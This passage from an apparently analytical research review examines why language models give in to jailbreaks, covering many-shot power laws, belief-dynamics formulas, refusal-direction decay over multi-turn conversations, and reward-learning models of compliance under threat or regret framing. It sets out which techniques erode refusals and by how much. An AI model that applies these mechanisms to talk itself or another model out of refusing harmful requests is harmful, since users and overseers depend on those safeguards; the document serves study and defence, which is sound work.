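C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly examples take effect, and K is the limit the curve approaches. If C is 4, α is 0.5 and K is 0, the typical probability of the unwanted reply is about 2% after one example, 37% after 16 and 61% after 64.

Ordinary safety training made the unwanted replies less likely at the start but did not reduce α, so this kind of training delays the failure without preventing it. In the example, doubling C would lower the probability of an unwanted reply after 16 examples from 37% to 14%, but 64 examples would bring it back to 37%.

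Anil and colleagues found power laws on harmless tasks too, such as trivia and common-sense questions. They concluded that the failure probably arises from the same mechanisms as in-context learning. The curve alone is limited evidence for this, because they also described two different mechanisms that produce power laws in a simplified model. Their results from varying the topic of the examples are more informative. Examples from a single topic did not affect requests on another topic, but a mixture of other topics worked about as well as examples on the same topic as the request. This is hard to explain by topic carry-over, but it would be expected if the model infers a general policy from varied cases.

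Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, replicated the effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and treated it as Bayesian updating. Each example is evidence that the model should answer as a certain character would, such as someone with psychopathic traits. Steering the activations changes how likely the model considers that character to begin with. Their formula is

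log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of steering, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The model switches to the new behaviour when the log odds pass zero. If b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the switch comes after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds brings it forward to four.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it. It also predicted the number of examples needed for the switch, with a correlation of 0.97. These predictions are much more exact than those of any psychological account of jailbreaks. But they concern yes-or-no answers about personality and a sentiment-labelling task, not open-ended harmful requests.

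### What happens over a long conversation

All these directions and classifiers can mislead if their meaning changes during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to simple questions. They then gave the model a conversation in which the assistant made increasingly extravagant claims about chakras. By the end, the true answers to questions about chakras were on the "false" side. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

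The change occurred even though Gemma had only read a script and had not written the replies itself. Science-fiction stories clearly labelled as fiction had much less effect. When two models argued opposite sides in the script, the representations switched with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs. They warn about construct validity, because a direction that tracks truth in short contexts may track something else in long ones.

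*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) measured activity along the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Activity was 2.35 for the original request, 0.13 after one turn of conversation, 0.08 after two and about −0.01 after three. The paper interprets this as an effect of earlier compliance that builds over turns, but about 94% of the fall came with the first turn. The wording also changed between the original request and the conversation, so the model's earlier reply may not have caused the fall.

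Compliance does not always increase with each turn, either. *TAF-MED* (2026) followed 4,000 conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. If pressure only built up over the conversation, the rate should not have fallen at the third reply, although the content of the third message may have contributed to the decline.

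### One failure at three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why its behaviour suits that problem. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Researchers often treat a language model's attention heads and weights as its implementation. Explanations at different levels can be true at the same time.

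In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) work at the computational level, explaining a model's errors by the task it was trained to do. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but the method remains useful because the researchers used the training task to predict in advance which items would be harder.

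McCoy and colleagues did not test refusals and left instruction tuning for later work. If their reasoning extends to safety, a refusal should be less reliable where it would be an improbable continuation of the conversation, though they did not make this prediction.

When a model becomes more likely to grant a request after granting an earlier one, the explanation at the computational level is that, in written text, someone who has just granted one such request usually grants the next. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues expresses this idea precisely for repeated examples.

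At the algorithmic level, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) examines five conversations that ended in a harmful answer. The researchers kept the final answer word for word and varied how many of the preceding turns Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a hardened version of it could read. A classifier trained on single exchanges labelled each token of the answer as harmful or harmless. It labelled fewer tokens harmful as the context included more of the earlier turns. The biggest drop usually came when the researchers restored the first of the missing turns.

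*SpecCloak* (2026) cites work by Deng and colleagues, who found that attention heads that favour continuing the text compete with heads related to safety.

| Level | Question | Answer for this case |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Why would a text predictor behave this way? | Answers to similar questions tend to follow one another |
| Algorithmic | What changes inside the model? | It represents the same answer as less harmful |
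| Implementational | Which parts do it? | Continuation heads outweigh safety heads |

The place of "consistency pressure" in the table depends on what the term means. If it means only that models tend to continue as they began, it restates the computational answer and does not compete with the others. If it means that the model treats its earlier reply as a commitment, it is a claim about the algorithm, and the effect should depend on whether the model wrote that reply.

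Bullwinkel and colleagues tested something close to this. They put the whole earlier conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the models generally still complied. Similarly, when Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels in examples of insulting replies, the starting point of the curve changed, but further examples took effect at nearly the same rate. Lampinen and colleagues' scripts also worked, even though another model had written them.

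These results count against a commitment to one's own words, at least in the models tested, but they are not decisive. Bullwinkel and colleagues used only five conversations, and the model might have recognised its own replies without the labels. Their classifier was trained on single exchanges, so some of the apparent fall in harm could be the kind of shift that Lampinen and colleagues describe. Changing the harm representation while keeping the conversation the same would test whether that representation causes compliance.

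So the non-psychological accounts do not automatically replace the psychological ones. The two compete only where they make claims at the same level, and experiments can then decide between them. In this case, the psychological account that claims more than that the model is continuing the text has done worse.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

Some critics reject all psychological explanations because a language model only predicts the next token. Hussain and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, humans would be "just next-child producers" and could not think, because evolution selected them for leaving descendants. A simple training objective can produce a complicated system, and predicting human writing may even favour a system that models the writers' motives.

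They add that the description is out of date because developers also train models on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the computation still goes into predicting text, though.

The rebuttal succeeds against the argument that a predictor could not have anything like dissonance, but it provides no evidence that any model does. Hussain and colleagues say they are not making a positive case. They also exempt research such as McCoy and colleagues' from their criticism. Unlike the slogan, which yields no predictions, McCoy and colleagues' approach uses the training objective to predict particular errors.

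Hussain and colleagues recommend judging models by what can be observed, with the same standards for models and people. For jailbreaks, observing replies is often not enough. One model may no longer represent a request as harmful, while another represents the harm but does not refuse. Both may give the same answer, but developers would need to fix them differently. Consistent standards are still useful because circular explanations are equally poor for people and models.

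### Making psychological models compete

Researchers can make psychological accounts more exact by writing them as equations and comparing how well they fit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for sequences of requests in *Profiling the Irrational Agent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They adapted the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people learn from wins and losses which decks of cards to choose. In each of 50 turns, a language model chose whether to refuse or comply, then received feedback. The feedback and framing differed between eight scenarios. In the "regret" scenario, the model learned what it had missed by refusing, while other scenarios used threats or authority.

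The equations extend the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of conditioning from 1972. The value Q of an action changes in proportion to the surprise in its reward r:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

The learning rate α can be larger for good surprises than for bad ones. Yang and colleagues report averages of 0.74 and 0.18, respectively. With these rates, a reward of 1 raises Q from 0 to 0.74, and a following loss of 1 lowers it only to 0.43. The full model also includes a general leaning towards compliance, a tendency to repeat the last choice (inertia), a factor for how large a reward seems, and a measure of how strongly choices favour the better option.

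Yang and colleagues compared 22 versions of this model, which differed in how they learned and in whether they included the leaning, inertia and reward perception. The version with separate learning rates and all three additions fitted best. But every other version is a special case of it, so it must fit the same data at least as well as they do. The two measures they used, likelihood and a pseudo-R² based on it, do not penalise extra parameters. A fairer test would fit each version to some conversations and use it to predict others.

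All 22 rival models were versions of one psychological theory, and the only other comparison was with a null model. Yang and colleagues did not include a model of in-context learning like that of Bigelow and colleagues, or one that used activity along the refusal direction. The study therefore shows which parts improve the fit of a learning model, but it does not show that learning from reward explains compliance better than continuing a pattern does. The inertia term could itself represent pattern continuation.

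The scenarios had large effects. On the study's average measure of vulnerability, the neutral scenario scored 0.00, larger numerical rewards 0.28, threats 0.65 and regret 0.76. This is good evidence that the wording of feedback matters, regardless of which equations are correct.

The forced choice may also have affected the results. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models are less likely to refuse when they must answer with a single letter. The format alone cannot explain the compliance in the gambling study, because the neutral scenario used it too and produced none, but it could have made models more sensitive to the other scenarios. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two options simplify real conversation and that their parameters summarise behaviour and are not established mechanisms. They also set the temperature to zero, which partly explains why the choices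 appear so decisive.

An experiment could distinguish learning from reward from pattern continuation by testing cases where they predict opposite results. Researchers could show a language model a history in which an assistant complied repeatedly and lost points each time. The Rescorla–Wagner model without inertia predicts that compliance will fall, because its value has fallen. A model that counts each compliant turn as evidence of how the assistant behaves predicts that compliance will rise. In a second history, the assistant would refuse repeatedly and lose points, which reverses both predictions. Researchers could first fit both models to other conversations, then test which better predicts the replies to these two histories.
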